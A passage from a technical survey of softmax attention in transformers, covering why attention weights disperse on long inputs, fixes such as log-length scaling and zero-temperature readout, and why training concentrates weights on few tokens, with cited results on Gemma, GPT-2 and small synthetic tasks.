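| Previous token, Yang and colleagues | 6 points after dividing by the temperature | $1/n$, or $1/i^2$ at position $i$ when generating text | Exact real numbers | Fixed |
| Any average-hard transformer, Yang and colleagues | $\gamma(n)$, which may shrink with length | Slightly lower than $\gamma(n)$, by a logarithmic factor | Exact real numbers | Same as the original |
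| Turing machines, Brösamle and Eckstein | At least $1/\sqrt{d}$ before enlarging the matrices | Fixed, with query and key matrices that grow slowly with the maximum context | Low, with a few more exponent bits for very long contexts | Depth and width grow as the logarithm of the maximum context |
| Padded transformers, Svete and colleagues | At least the smallest difference the number format allows | Depends on $n$ | Bits grow as $\ln n$ | Parameters may depend on $n$, and filler tokens grow as a power of $n$ |
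| Turing machines by counting, Jiang and colleagues | None needed for even averages | $1/\ln n$ | Bits grow in proportion to the simulated steps | Fixed, but with exponentially many tokens |
| Turing machines by rounding, Zhou and Lu | 256, with a single winner | Fixed | 32-bit softmax in which small exponentials become 0 | Fixed parameters, with more repetitions or a longer context for larger problems |

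## Why weights spread out as the input grows

A softmax head whose scores stay within fixed limits cannot keep a large weight on any single token as the input grows. Veličković and colleagues prove this in a few lines. Suppose every score lies between $m$ and $M$, and let $\delta = M - m$. The numerator of a token's weight is at most $e^{M/T}$, and each of the $n$ terms in the denominator is at least $e^{m/T}$. Exchanging $m$ and $M$ gives a lower limit in the same way, so every token's weight satisfies

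$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{-\delta/T} \;\le\; p_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\,e^{\delta/T} .$$

If $\delta$ and $T$ stay the same, both limits halve whenever $n$ doubles, an effect called dispersion. Hahn's lemma starts from nearly the same upper limit but then bounds the network's output.

Their theorem shows that the scores in a transformer have such limits. It assumes that the input vectors come from a finite set (the vocabulary), that every layer is either a continuous feedforward network or softmax attention, that the temperature is fixed and positive, and that the head attends to all $n$ tokens. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a length at which every weight in the head is below $\varepsilon$. The proof follows the vectors through the layers. A finite set of vectors is bounded, a continuous function maps a closed and bounded region to another such region, and a weighted average of vectors lies in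 the smallest convex region that contains them. Queries and keys therefore stay in a region that doesn't depend on $n$, however many layers came before, so their dot products have fixed limits.

The proof uses finiteness only to keep the inputs bounded, so it also works with bounded position embeddings and with rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys without changing their length. The theorem doesn't apply to a head that sees only a fixed window of recent tokens, because its $n$ stops growing. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) proves limits proportional to $1/n$ for any weights of the form $F(s_i)/\sum_j F(s_j)$, where $F$ is smooth, positive and independent of $n$, so replacing the exponential with another such function doesn't stop the weights from spreading out. Sparsemax isn't of this form, because its threshold depends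 on all the scores together.

### Finding the largest of many items

The maximum-retrieval network from the first section shows dispersion in practice. Each item in a set has a priority, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and one of ten classes. The network must output the class of the item with the highest priority, and it trained on sets of 5 to 16 items. Over ten training runs, its average accuracy was 98.6 percent at 16 items, 81.3 percent at 256, 53.8 percent at 1,024 and 22.6 percent at 4,096. At 16,384 items it was 12.4 percent, barely better than guessing. In the heat maps, the weight is concentrated on one item in small sets and becomes more even as the sets grow.

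A head's weights can disperse and still strongly favor high priorities. Suppose, for illustration, that the score is 100 times the priority. With 16 items, the two highest priorities are 1/17 apart on average, which is a score gap of 5.9, and at that gap the top item gets more than 99 percent of the weight. With 4,096 items, the top item gets about 2.4 percent. But the roughly 41 items with priorities above 0.99, the top 1 percent, still hold 63 percent of the weight, and that share stays the same as the set grows. The task still fails because those items belong to all ten classes and the head returns a mixture.

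Veličković and colleagues also prove that errors must eventually occur as the input grows. If a set has one item of value $a$ and $n-1$ copies of a lower value $b$, the weight on $a$ eventually becomes too small for the number format to register. The head then returns the same output as for $n$ copies of $b$, so the network gets at least one of the two sets wrong. With 32-bit numbers and a spread of 5.69, the average they measured in a language model, the proof guarantees an error only above about 2.5 billion items. The trained network breaks down at hundreds of items, where many items have nearly the same priority as the top one.

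They found a similar trend in Gemma 2B, one of Google's open language models. When they asked it for the maximum of a list of numbers, the entropy of the heads in its first block rose as the list grew. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy figures. The largest possible entropy, $\ln n$, also rises with length, so entropy would rise even in a head that kept weighting the same kinds of token in the same ratios. The first-block heads may also play no part in finding the maximum.

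### Score spreads in trained models

How soon dispersion matters depends on the spread. Veličković and colleagues ran two Gemma models on a source code file of about 4,000 tokens and reported the spread across all their attention heads:

| Model | Smallest | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 2.28 | 5.69 | 14.78 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.09 | 5.82 | 32.74 |

By the gap formula from the second section, Gemma 2B's average spread of 5.69 limits any single weight to 6.9 percent at 4,000 tokens and $T = 1$. A weight of 50 percent needs a spread of about 8.3, and 90 percent needs about 10.5. The maximum weight is 0.24 percent at Gemma 2B's smallest spread and 99.8 percent at its largest, so the average head can't be sharp at this length, but a few can be almost one-hot. If the reported deviation of ±2.05 is the standard deviation across heads, at most 15 percent of Gemma 2B's heads can have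 a spread of 10.5 or more, whatever the shape of the distribution. For Gemma 7B, with ±2.61, the limit is 24 percent.

These caps depend on how the spread was measured. Veličković and colleagues define it for one query but don't say how they combined many queries into one number per head. If they took the highest and lowest scores over all queries, no single query can have a larger spread, and the caps hold for every row of the heat map. If they averaged over queries, a head with an average of 5.69 may still be very sharp on a few of them. Their formula for the scores also omits the division by $\sqrt{d}$. If the measurement omitted it too, the real spreads are smaller and the caps are lower. Finally, a single file of code may not contain what a given head responds to most strongly, so a low spread on this file doesn't show that the head is never sharp.

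A low spread also doesn't prevent a group of tokens from holding most of the weight. The smallest share of the context that can hold 90 percent is

$$\frac{9}{9 + e^{\delta/T}},$$

which is 3 percent for a spread of 5.69. That is about 120 tokens out of 4,000, or nearly 3,800 out of 128,000. At a fixed spread the 90 percent count therefore grows at least in proportion to the length, once that smallest share amounts to more than one token.

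Veličković and colleagues offer two possible reasons why training keeps the spread of scores this small. Noise in the training labels discourages very large parameters, and once softmax puts nearly all the weight on one token, the gradient that would push the other scores further down weakens. Dispersed weights in one layer can also reduce the spread of scores in the next. If every token attends evenly to all tokens, the outputs are all the same average, and a following layer that received only those outputs would have a spread of zero. Residual connections (which add each token's previous vector back in) and causal masks prevent this complete collapse.

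Mudarisov and colleagues tested their theory on the 144-head version of GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, using text from *War and Peace*. For each head, they added up the weighted vectors of the $N$ tokens with the highest weights and measured the distance from this sum to the weighted vector of each remaining token. With $N = 5$, the total of these distances grew roughly linearly as the text lengthened from 32 to 1,024 tokens. At 1,024 tokens, the total leveled off once $N$ passed 20. The distances became statistically indistinguishable from those expected for $N$ randomly chosen tokens once $N$ reached about 6 percent of the text's length, or some 60 tokens at 1,024. They conclude that a head can separate only a small subset of tokens before it behaves as if its weights were uniform.

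The 6 percent figure is consistent with only a small part of the context standing out, but the tests provide little evidence about dispersion itself. A total over all the remaining tokens grows almost automatically as their number increases. Failing to tell two distributions apart also doesn't show that they are equal. And GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens, so the tests don't go beyond the lengths it was trained on.

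### Adaptive temperature

Veličković and colleagues tried to restore some sharpness to a trained head by changing its temperature. Their method computes the weights, measures their entropy, uses a fitted curve to choose a temperature for that entropy, and recomputes the weights. To fit the curve, they generated sets in which the largest item did not have the highest score and found the temperature that gave this item the most weight. The best temperature lies between zero, which would give the item no weight, and very high values, which would give all items equal weight. They never raise the temperature above 1. For weights with an entropy of 2, which correspond to about seven equally weighted tokens, their formula gives a temperature of roughly 0.48.

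The gains on maximum retrieval were statistically significant but small. Accuracy rose from 70.1 to 72.5 percent at 512 items, from 53.8 to 57.7 percent at 1,024, and from 22.6 to 24.9 percent at 4,096. The curve used to set the temperature from the entropy may be part of the reason the gains were small. With the published coefficients, it stops producing usable temperatures below 1 when the entropy passes about 6, which is the entropy of roughly 400 equally weighted items, so it cannot sharpen the heads whose weights have spread out most.

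The same curve did not work well when Veličković and colleagues applied it to a trained Gemma 2B on CLRS-Text, a benchmark in which language models carry out thirty textbook algorithms. Numbers in that benchmark often take up several tokens, so a rule that pushes weight towards a single token is wrong for the task. When they also used the adaptive softmax during fine-tuning, the model did better than an ordinary fine-tuned Gemma on nearly all thirty algorithms. But fine-tuning meant the heads could also learn queries and keys that suit the rule, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from less dispersion. They call the method ad hoc and note that their theorem still applies to it.

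### Scaling scores with the logarithm of the length

A more common approach is to multiply the scores by a factor that grows with the number of tokens. With a factor of $\gamma \ln n$, a score $s$ enters the softmax as

$$e^{\gamma s \ln n} = n^{\gamma s},$$

and a token that leads all the others by a gap $g$ gets the weight

$$\frac{n^{\gamma g}}{n^{\gamma g} + n - 1} .$$

As $n$ grows, this approaches 1 if $\gamma g$ is greater than 1. If $\gamma g$ is less than 1, it falls towards 0, though more slowly than $1/n$. If $\gamma g$ equals 1, it stays just over one half, as in the construction for FIRST in the previous section.

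Several long-context models and methods scale their scores this way. *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues) lists a factor proportional to $\ln n$ for Qwen (a family of language models from Alibaba), SWAN-GPT and a softmax variant called SSMax, and $(\ln n)^2$ for YaRN, a method that extends the context of trained models.

The Gemma spreads illustrate the possible effect of a logarithmic factor. Going from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens multiplies $\ln n$ by 1.42. The table shows the largest weight a single token could get if the spread before scaling stays the same.

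| Spread at 4,000 tokens | Cap at 4,000 tokens | Cap at 128,000, unscaled | Cap at 128,000, scores × 1.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.69 | 6.9% | 0.23% | 2.4% |
| 10.5 | 90% | 22% | 96% |
| 14.78 | 99.8% | 95% | 99.99% |

Log-length scaling lets a head become sharper as the context grows if the head's spread is above $\ln 4{,}000 \approx 8.3$. The average Gemma head is below this threshold, so scaling slows its dispersion without stopping it. Scaling therefore helps heads stay concentrated if they could already concentrate at the shorter length, but it can't make a diffuse head sharp.

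Chen and colleagues prove that the logarithm is the right order of growth in a simplified model. The query, key and value matrices do nothing, all token vectors have length 1 when the head compares them, and any two different tokens have the same dot product $\rho$, between 0 and 1. Each token therefore scores itself at 1 and every other token at $\rho$. After scaling, its own term in the softmax is $n^{\gamma}$ and the other terms add up to about $n^{1+\gamma\rho}$. The two are equal when

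$$\gamma = \frac{1}{1-\rho} .$$

Below this value, the weights become nearly uniform as $n$ grows, and without residual connections a single layer turns all the tokens toward one direction. Above it, each token attends only to itself, so the layer passes its input through unchanged. This abrupt change in the limit of large $n$ is a phase transition.

For $\rho = 0.5$ the critical $\gamma$ is 2. With 1,000 tokens, a token's attention weight on itself is 15 percent at $\gamma = 1.5$, 50 percent at 2 and 85 percent at 2.5. With a million tokens, the figures are 3, 50 and 97 percent. The transition is gradual at practical lengths, so the factor can be somewhat off the critical value without serious harm.

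For the question of selection, the model's main weakness is that weight can concentrate only on the query's own token. Chen and colleagues relax the assumption of equal dot products and still find a change of behavior at a multiple of $\ln n$. With a further assumption about how the dot products vary, they also find an intermediate range of $\gamma$ in which each token's weight concentrates on a small set of others. That range looks more like useful attention than either extreme. Gradients behave similarly to the tokens. Below the critical value, very little of the training signal passes through the attention step, and above it the signal keeps its size.

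### When keys lie close to the query

Different assumptions about the scores give different scaling laws. Chen and colleagues discuss an analysis that treats scores as correlated normal random variables and finds a critical factor proportional to $\sqrt{\ln n}$. The highest of $n$ independent normal draws lies about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations above the mean, so the top score moves further from most of the others as tokens are added, even without scaling. Less scaling is therefore needed.

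Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, get a power of $n$ instead. They fix one query, draw $n$ keys at random from the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, and multiply the dot products by a factor $\beta$. Only keys whose dot products with the query are within about $1/\beta$ of the maximum can compete for weight. For large $\beta$ these keys lie in a small patch around the query with a radius of about $1/\sqrt{\beta}$. The surface of the sphere has $d-1$ dimensions, so the expected number of keys in the patch is proportional to

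$$n\,\beta^{-(d-1)/2} .$$

This number stays constant if $\beta$ grows as $n^{2/(d-1)}$, which is the critical scale. If $\beta$ grows more slowly, more and more keys fall into the patch and every weight goes to zero. If it grows faster, the patch empties and the nearest key's weight goes to one. At the critical scale, a few keys keep substantial weights, and how the weight is divided among them remains random even for very large $n$.

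How the weights spread depends on how densely keys lie near the query, rather than on their overall distribution. If the keys occupy only a lower-dimensional surface that passes through the query, the surface's dimension replaces $d-1$. Bruno and colleagues see the logarithmic, root-logarithmic and power laws as results of different geometries, not as competing explanations. So no single length factor can be right for every head in a model unless the heads' keys are arranged alike.

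The power law probably doesn't describe ordinary heads. In 64 dimensions it requires a factor of only 1.12 between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, but it applies when the nearest keys are very close to the query. If keys are uniformly distributed in 64 dimensions, $10^{31.5}$ times as many are needed to make the typical distance to the nearest one (measured as 1 minus the dot product) ten times smaller. The law would be relevant if a trained head's keys had few effective dimensions. Bruno and colleagues tested their predictions on synthetic keys in three and five dimensions, where the largest weight rose from near 0 to near 1 around the predicted scale, so the geometry of keys in trained models still has to be measured.

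They also show that a head can return almost the right content while each of its weights tends to zero. As long as $\beta$ grows without limit, the head's output approaches the vector that a perfect match to the query would supply. This holds at, above and below the critical scale. Below it, the head averages over an ever larger number of keys, but these keys get ever closer to the query, so their value vectors (here a fixed linear function of the keys) become nearly identical. In maximum retrieval, the same degree of dispersion makes the head fail, because an item's class is unrelated to its priority and close rivals usually have the wrong class.

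### Scores that are slightly wrong

*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) separates dispersion from two other reasons attention fails on large inputs. Learned scores may be too inexact to rank closely matched items, and small errors may build up when a network applies the same layer many times.

Mohsenvand used the card game SET to isolate dispersion. Each card has several attributes, and three cards form a set if every attribute is either the same on all three or different on all three. The layer is given one card and must detect whether any two cards on the table complete a set with it, so it attends to pairs of cards. The number of pairs grows from 28 with 8 cards to 66,066 with 364. In a layer whose weights were set by hand to give correct scores, a temperature tuned for 8 cards failed at 48 cards and above, and one tuned for 32 cards failed at 256 and above. A temperature that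 fell with the logarithm of the number of pairs worked at every size tried, up to 364 cards.

Trained layers behaved similarly. Six layers trained on tables of 8 cards averaged 72.0 percent accuracy at 364 cards, with three at chance. Multiplying their scores by 2, 4 and 8 raised the average to 83.1, 98.7 and 99.7 percent. At a temperature of zero, where the layer takes only the highest-scoring pair, the average was 99.8 percent. The scores had ranked the right pair first nearly every time, but softmax had given the other pairs too much combined weight.

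The result was different for maximum retrieval, where Mohsenvand retrained the softmax network of Veličković and colleagues and examined how its scores depend on the items. Within each class, the score rises with priority, as it should, but each class also has its own small offset. Across 20 trained networks, these offsets were 1.9 to 6.0 thousandths of the priority range. In a set of 16 items, neighboring priorities are about 59 thousandths apart, so training almost never penalizes such an offset. In a set of 4,096, they are about a quarter of a thousandth apart, and near the top the network ranks items by class as much as by priority.

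Setting the temperature to zero therefore helped only partly. At 4,096 items, it raised accuracy from 17.6 to 36.3 percent, so removing dispersion recovered less than a quarter of the lost accuracy. The offsets alone predicted each network's accuracy at zero temperature to within half a point on average. The retrained networks did worse than the originals, by up to 18.5 points at some sizes, so the exact split may not hold for the originals. But score errors of a few thousandths are ordinary in trained networks, and lowering the temperature can't correct them.

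In a network that searches graphs by applying one layer repeatedly, error built up over the steps. The margin between the right answer and the best wrong one was about 15 at the search depths seen in training. Deeper in the graph, it fell to between 4.4 and −0.6, where a negative margin means the network's answer is wrong. Mohsenvand avoided this by rebuilding the network's internal state at each step from the input and a set of yes-or-no results, so that no inexact number passes from one step to the next.

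### Reading the same weights at zero temperature

A third kind of network also trained on maximum retrieval with at most 16 items. Its input specifies which item in every pair has the higher priority. The network counts how many rivals outrank each item and picks the item with the lowest count. In one version, the tests for whether a rival counts are soft, returning numbers between 0 and 1, and a softmax turns the counts into weights. This version is right 42 percent of the time at 4,096 items. But with the same learned parameters at zero temperature, it is right on at least 99.96 percent of sets at every size up to 16,384, in each of ten training runs.

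Dispersion only partly explains the network's failure at 4,096 items. The soft tests also let rivals through at rates that differ between classes by 1.2 to 2.7 thousandths on average. Over 4,095 rivals, this changes the count by roughly 5 to 11, whereas the best item leads the second best by only 1. At zero temperature each test returns exactly yes or no, which removes these small errors before the network adds up the results. The result shows that the network had learned the right comparisons, but not that a standard head, which unlike this network has to compute its scores from the priorities themselves, would be just as accurate without softmax.

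Mohsenvand also trained a version with yes-or-no tests from the start, using the slope of a smooth function in place of the missing gradient. This version was right on at least 99.95 percent of sets at every size, and it erred only on sets whose two highest priorities were equal in the computer's arithmetic. Veličković and colleagues note that training large transformers with hard attention tends not to work well. Mohsenvand's result doesn't contradict that, because it comes from a small network on a task with built-in comparisons.

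They also expect zero temperature to harm a transformer already trained with softmax. A sharp head needs large matrices, which encourage overfitting and so make the wrong item more likely to score highest. When that happens, softmax still gives the right item some weight, while zero temperature gives it none.

Both positions make sense because zero temperature gives the right output only when the top-scoring token supplies the right answer, while softmax can do better when that answer is spread over several tokens. Suppose one token scores 1.0 and carries the answer 4, while two others score 0.9 and carry the correct answer, 7. Softmax at $T = 1$ puts 64 percent of the weight on 7, but zero temperature returns 4. CLRS-Text provides a practical case, because some of its numbers span several tokens and no single token holds the whole number. Heads that compute averages are even more vulnerable.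 At zero temperature, a head that counts by giving all tokens almost equal scores would return whichever token scored highest because of rounding error.

Zero temperature helps if one token holds the answer and the ranking is right at that input length, as in SET and in the counting network. It can help even when the ranking is usually wrong. Mohsenvand's detailed comparison of the retrained softmax networks went up to sets of 4,096 items. At that size, the top-scoring item gave the wrong class on 64 percent of sets, yet zero temperature doubled accuracy because the soft average contained even less information about the right class.

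Multiplying a head's scores by increasingly large factors, as in the SET experiment, takes little compute and shows which case applies to a trained model. If accuracy on long inputs keeps rising as the multiplier grows, the scores already ranked the tokens correctly and dispersion was lowering accuracy. If accuracy levels off well below its value on short inputs, the scores need to be better. If it falls, the model was using the tokens with lower weights.

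## Why training concentrates weights even when the task does not need it

A head can put most of its weight on one token even when spreading the weight equally would solve the task just as well. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion prove in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* that training alone can cause this, at least in a very small model.

The model keeps only the last step of an attention head, the weighted average for one query. Its parameters are $p$ value vectors $v_1, \dots, v_p$ and $p$ scores $a_1, \dots, a_p$, which training can change freely because no query or key matrices produce them. With weights $s = \mathrm{softmax}(a)$, the output is $\sum_i s_i v_i$. The task is to make this output point along a fixed direction $\beta_*$, which has length 1 here, and the loss is the logistic loss

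$$\mathcal{L} = \ln(1 + e^{-m}), \qquad m = \sum_i s_i u_i, \qquad u_i = \beta_* \cdot v_i .$$

The loss depends only on the output, so the task itself favors no token. For example, if every value vector equals $c\,\beta_*$, uniform and one-hot attention weights give the same loss, which goes to zero as $c$ grows.

### How a small lead grows

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let $\gamma = 1/(1+e^m)$ be the strength of the training signal, which is ½ at a margin of zero and approaches 0 as the margin grows. Giving token $i$ more weight lowers the loss at the rate $\gamma u_i$. Passing this signal through the softmax Jacobian gives the change in the scores, and each value vector moves towards $\beta_*$ in proportion to its weight:

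$$\frac{da_i}{dt} = \gamma\, s_i\,(u_i - m), \qquad \frac{du_i}{dt} = \gamma\, s_i .$$

The margin $m$ is also the average usefulness under the current weights, so tokens more useful than average gain score and less useful ones lose it. A token with more weight also gets a larger share of each update to the value vectors, which makes it even more useful. Replicator dynamics in evolutionary theory have the same form, where traits with above-average fitness spread through a population.

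The theorem assumes that all scores start at zero and that no two tokens start equally useful. The second assumption almost certainly holds when the value vectors are random. The ranking of tokens by usefulness then never changes, and the differences in usefulness only grow. The token that starts most useful is the one whose random starting vector has the largest component along $\beta_*$. As the loss goes to zero, its weight goes to 1 and all other weights go to 0.

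Concentration is slow, however. The other tokens' weights fall only as $1/(\ln t)^2$, where $t$ is the training time. For two tokens, the equations imply that

$$(u_1 - u_2)^2 = \delta^2 + 4\sinh^2(g/2),$$

where $\delta$ is the initial difference in usefulness and $g$ is the score gap. Starting from $\delta = 0.1$ and a margin of zero, this gives:

| Weight on the leader | Difference in usefulness | Loss |
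|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| 75% | 1.16 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 2.67 | 0.004 |
| 99% | 9.85 | 0.000002 |

Most of the sharpening happens after the model has almost solved the task. When the loss has fallen by 84 percent, the largest attention weight is still only 60 percent of the total. So a model that stops training early may have fairly flat weights on a task where much longer training would make them one-hot.

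How fast the scores learn relative to the value vectors also affects how concentrated the weights become. If the scores in this example learned four times as fast as the value vectors, the leader would reach 90 percent of the weight when the loss had fallen to 0.09 instead of 0.004. *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026) reports such an effect, so an optimizer setting can change how selective a head looks.

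### Regression, sigmoid attention and the limits of the proof

Attention weights concentrate only partially when the model has to match a target vector exactly under squared loss. The training signal is proportional to the remaining error, which shrinks exponentially, so the signal summed over all of training is finite. With logistic loss, the sum grows without limit because a larger margin always lowers the loss a little more.

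Suppose two tokens start with weights of 60 and 40 percent and value vectors of zero, and the target has length 1. Solving the equations for squared loss gives the first token a final weight of 64 percent. If the target is five times as long, the value vectors have to grow more, and the first token ends with about 93 percent. Partial concentration can therefore look like a clear choice in a heat map. Varre and colleagues also find sharper weights in regression problems where some parts of the error shrink more slowly than others, because the signal lasts longer there.

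Sigmoid attention lacks the effect. It passes each score separately through the function $1/(1+e^{-x})$, so the weights don't have to sum to 1. Training raises a token's score whenever its own usefulness is positive, without subtracting an average. The effect depends more on the shared total than on the exponential. Dividing squared scores by their sum can also drive the weights to one-hot, but dividing the plain scores by their sum is usually too weak to do so.

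The proof simplifies real training in several ways. It gives each token its own score and value vector, whereas a real head computes them for all tokens in all texts from the same three matrices. It also assumes a fixed target direction, and it can reduce the dynamics to two simple equations because the gradient always points along that direction. Gradient flow leaves out the randomness and adaptive step sizes of real training. In regression experiments, the weights still polarized when the gradient didn't stay aligned with the target, which suggests that alignment makes the proof easier but isn't essential for polarization.

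### A task that any token can solve

To test whether a transformer behaves in the same way, Varre and colleagues built a classification task with four labels. They divided the vocabulary into four separate groups, one for each label, and drew every token of a sequence from the same group, so any single token is enough to determine the label. They trained transformers without position information on 10,000 sequences, using a special classification token to collect information from the other tokens.

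The researchers then took two sequences with different labels and replaced the token with the largest weight in one with the token with the largest weight in the other. Each sequence had about ten ordinary tokens, so roughly nine still supported the original label. The swap would hardly affect a head that weighted all tokens equally and had value vectors of similar size. But it easily flipped the prediction of the softmax transformer with one layer and one head to the label of the inserted token.

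This head meets both conditions for selection from the first section. Its weight depends on which token is present, and its output depends on that token. In a single layer without position information, each word has a fixed score for a given query, so the same words outscore the others wherever they occur. But nothing in the task favored those words, and relying on them made the model more fragile. Evidence that a model depends on the token it attends to therefore doesn't show that the task required attending to that token.

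The flips became rarer with more heads or layers, because different heads concentrated on different tokens. A large model may therefore have many one-hot heads and still use much of the context. The test also measures more than attention weights, since a top token with an unusually long value vector would be more likely to flip the answer.

### Attention sinks in a small transformer

If every position in a text needs the same output, the theorem extends to a whole table of attention weights. Every row then concentrates on the same token, which becomes an attention sink. The next section covers other explanations, in which sinks have a useful function.

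In the accompanying experiment, two-layer transformers read a start token, some random tokens, and then a token that matched one of the earlier ones. Their task, known as induction, was to predict the token that had followed the earlier match. No informed prediction is possible at the random positions. Varre and colleagues counted a second-layer head as a sink head if it gave the start token more than 90 percent of its attention weight at those positions, and they kept only models with more than 95 percent accuracy on the induction step.

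The experiments compared softmax with sigmoid attention and several other functions, with and without dividing the weights by their sum. Functions with positive weights and a fixed total consistently produced more sink heads than the same functions without the division, and more than functions that allow negative weights. Sigmoid attention also formed more sinks once its weights had to share a total, which fits the theorem.

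Sink formation also depended on the training objective. When the loss ignored the random positions, hardly any sinks formed with any attention function. When the loss included those positions at a reduced weight, the model benefited from making a constant, uninformative prediction there. The task created a use for a constant output, but it didn't require that output to come from a single token.

### Two matched models with 7 billion parameters

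Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, trained two language models of 7 billion parameters, one with sigmoid attention and one with softmax attention. Both used the same data and training recipe, a context of 4,096 tokens, and an extra normalization step after attention. The sigmoid model averaged 59.6 percent on a set of English benchmarks, and the softmax model 59.0. The sigmoid model did better on a trivia test (39.5 against 37.7 percent), while the softmax model did slightly better at predicting the last word of a passage (67.2 against 66.5 percent).

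Varre and colleagues ran both models on 1,000 text samples of at most 256 tokens and measured the average share of each head's weight that went to its top token. The softmax heads were significantly more concentrated. Because the two models had nearly equal ability, the extra concentration was probably not necessary for these benchmarks. Tasks that require finding one item in a very long text might give a different result.

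The comparison also suggests that the models learned different scores. Ramapuram and colleagues recommend subtracting $\ln n$ from each score $s$ before the sigmoid, so that the weight is

$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + n} .$$

With $n = 4{,}096$, this weight is close to $e^s/4{,}096$ as long as $s$ is well below 8.3. Dividing such weights by their total gives almost exactly the softmax weights, so if both models had the same moderate scores, the measure would be nearly the same for both. Either the sigmoid model learned smaller gaps between scores, or its top scores were so high that the sigmoid leveled off. Only smaller gaps would match the theory, and a histogram of the scores could be used to check which explanation is right.

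### Earlier theory: growing parameters and useful tokens

Earlier work explained concentration without this competition between value vectors. In *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) studied 104 checkpoints of the 220-million-parameter version of Google's language model T5. The norm of the parameters (their length as a single vector) grew as the square root of the number of training steps, while their direction stabilized. If all parameters keep growing at the same rate, the network approaches one with average-hard attention.

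For the same inputs, larger query and key matrices act like a lower softmax temperature. Their growth therefore concentrates attention when one position clearly scores highest, but positions with tied scores still get equal weight. Merrill and colleagues trained small language models and then multiplied the parameters by a large factor, after which most heads fell into two groups. One group attended to about one position and the other to about 41, the average number of visible tokens, so the same training had produced both heads that select one token and heads that average over all of them.

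To see how close larger models were to the limit, the researchers multiplied all parameters by 1,000 and compared the resulting vectors with the originals. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity was at least 0.9 in the last layer of T5 and XLNet, but 0.65 in RoBERTa. It reached 1.00 in the small models. Untrained models scored near zero, except T5, so training can't explain all of T5's similarity. The comparison also covers the output of whole layers, which can stay similar even if some heads' attention weights change a lot.

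Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, asked which token wins when the usefulness of each token is fixed in advance. Their model trains only the query $q$. Suppose that each training example has one most useful token, with key $k_{\text{best}}$. The max-margin solution is the shortest query for which

$$q \cdot (k_{\text{best}} - k_j) \ge 1$$

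for every other token $j$ in every example. As the length limit on the query is relaxed, the best query lines up with this solution. Multiplying the solution by 11.5 would produce a gap of at least 11.5, enough for 99 percent of the weight among 1,000 tokens.

Gradient descent doesn't always find this solution. Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that it does for a single training example in which all tokens except the most useful one are equally useful. In general, depending on where it starts, it can settle on tokens that are more useful than their closest alternatives but not necessarily the most useful overall. Even then, the data limit which tokens it can select. If "dog" determines the label and the other words don't, a head that concentrates on "dog" has learned something about the task.

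Later results also depend on assumptions about the data. In *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention*, Sheen, Chen and colleagues (2024) train the query and key matrices separately and find that training favors a product of the two with low nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values), which tends to favor matrices that use few directions. They assume that the useful tokens can be separated from the rest. The max-margin result in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) assumes that each sequence has exactly one relevant token.

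Tarzanagh and colleagues also trained a vision transformer on small images and tracked attention from its classification token to 256 image patches. As the query-key matrix grew, the weights concentrated on fewer patches, which looked relevant to the class. This agrees with their theory, but Varre and colleagues would also predict growing concentration. The theories differ when many tokens are equally useful. If the value vectors are fixed, none of these tokens has an advantage, but training the value vectors can turn a tiny accidental difference between tokens into a real one.

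### What keeps weights from becoming one-hot

As attention weights concentrate, the softmax saturates and the training signal weakens, which slows further concentration but doesn't reverse it. In a synthetic experiment by Tarzanagh and colleagues, the query stopped growing noticeably under ordinary gradient descent, while rescaling every gradient to the same length produced one-hot weights sooner. *Echo* (2026) derives this weakening for the query when keys and value vectors stay fixed, and *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) changes the softmax to strengthen the gradients.

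Uncertain labels can stop the weights from concentrating further. Suppose that, in the two-token example, 10 percent of the labels are wrong and nothing in the input reveals which ones. The best margin is then $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, because a larger one would raise the loss on the wrong labels by more than it lowered the loss on the right ones. The average training signal reaches zero at that margin, and the leading token's weight stops growing at about 60 percent. Language modeling involves similar uncertainty, since most texts have several plausible next words. The partial concentration found in regression is therefore probably a more accurate guide to language models than the one-hot limit.

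Label noise need not flatten the weights if the model can recognize the mislabeled examples. *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2024) studies sequences with one strongly relevant token, some weakly relevant ones (including one that points to the wrong class), and others that contain only noise. When the relevant signal is strong compared with the noise, attention learns to select the relevant token and the model doesn't fit the wrong labels. When the signal is weaker, attention selects different tokens in the correctly and incorrectly labeled examples, so the model fits both and can still do well on new data. A concentrated pattern on a training example may therefore reflect memorization of a wrong label.

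In entropy collapse, attention becomes very concentrated and training becomes unstable. According to *QUEST* (2026), if a token helps to reduce the loss, training can lengthen its key and the queries that attend to it. The longer key draws attention from many queries, which can lengthen those queries too, and the scores grow very large. *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* (2026) similarly traces saturated attention weights to growing query and key matrices, but notes that large scores alone don't prove instability.

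*Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (2023) associates collapse with large gradients rather than vanishing ones. Both findings can be right. When keys have very large norms, most queries are far from the point where two tokens get equal weight, so a small change in the query barely changes the weights. Near that point, the same change can move most of the weight from one token to the other, and larger key norms make the shift steeper.

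The same study found collapse even in models with many normalization layers. Its remedy, σReparam, divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value and multiplies the result by a learned number. This controls how fast the scores can grow. Query-key normalization acts more directly by rescaling every query and key before their dot product. In language-model experiments by Ramapuram and colleagues, it made both softmax and sigmoid attention much less sensitive to the learning rate.

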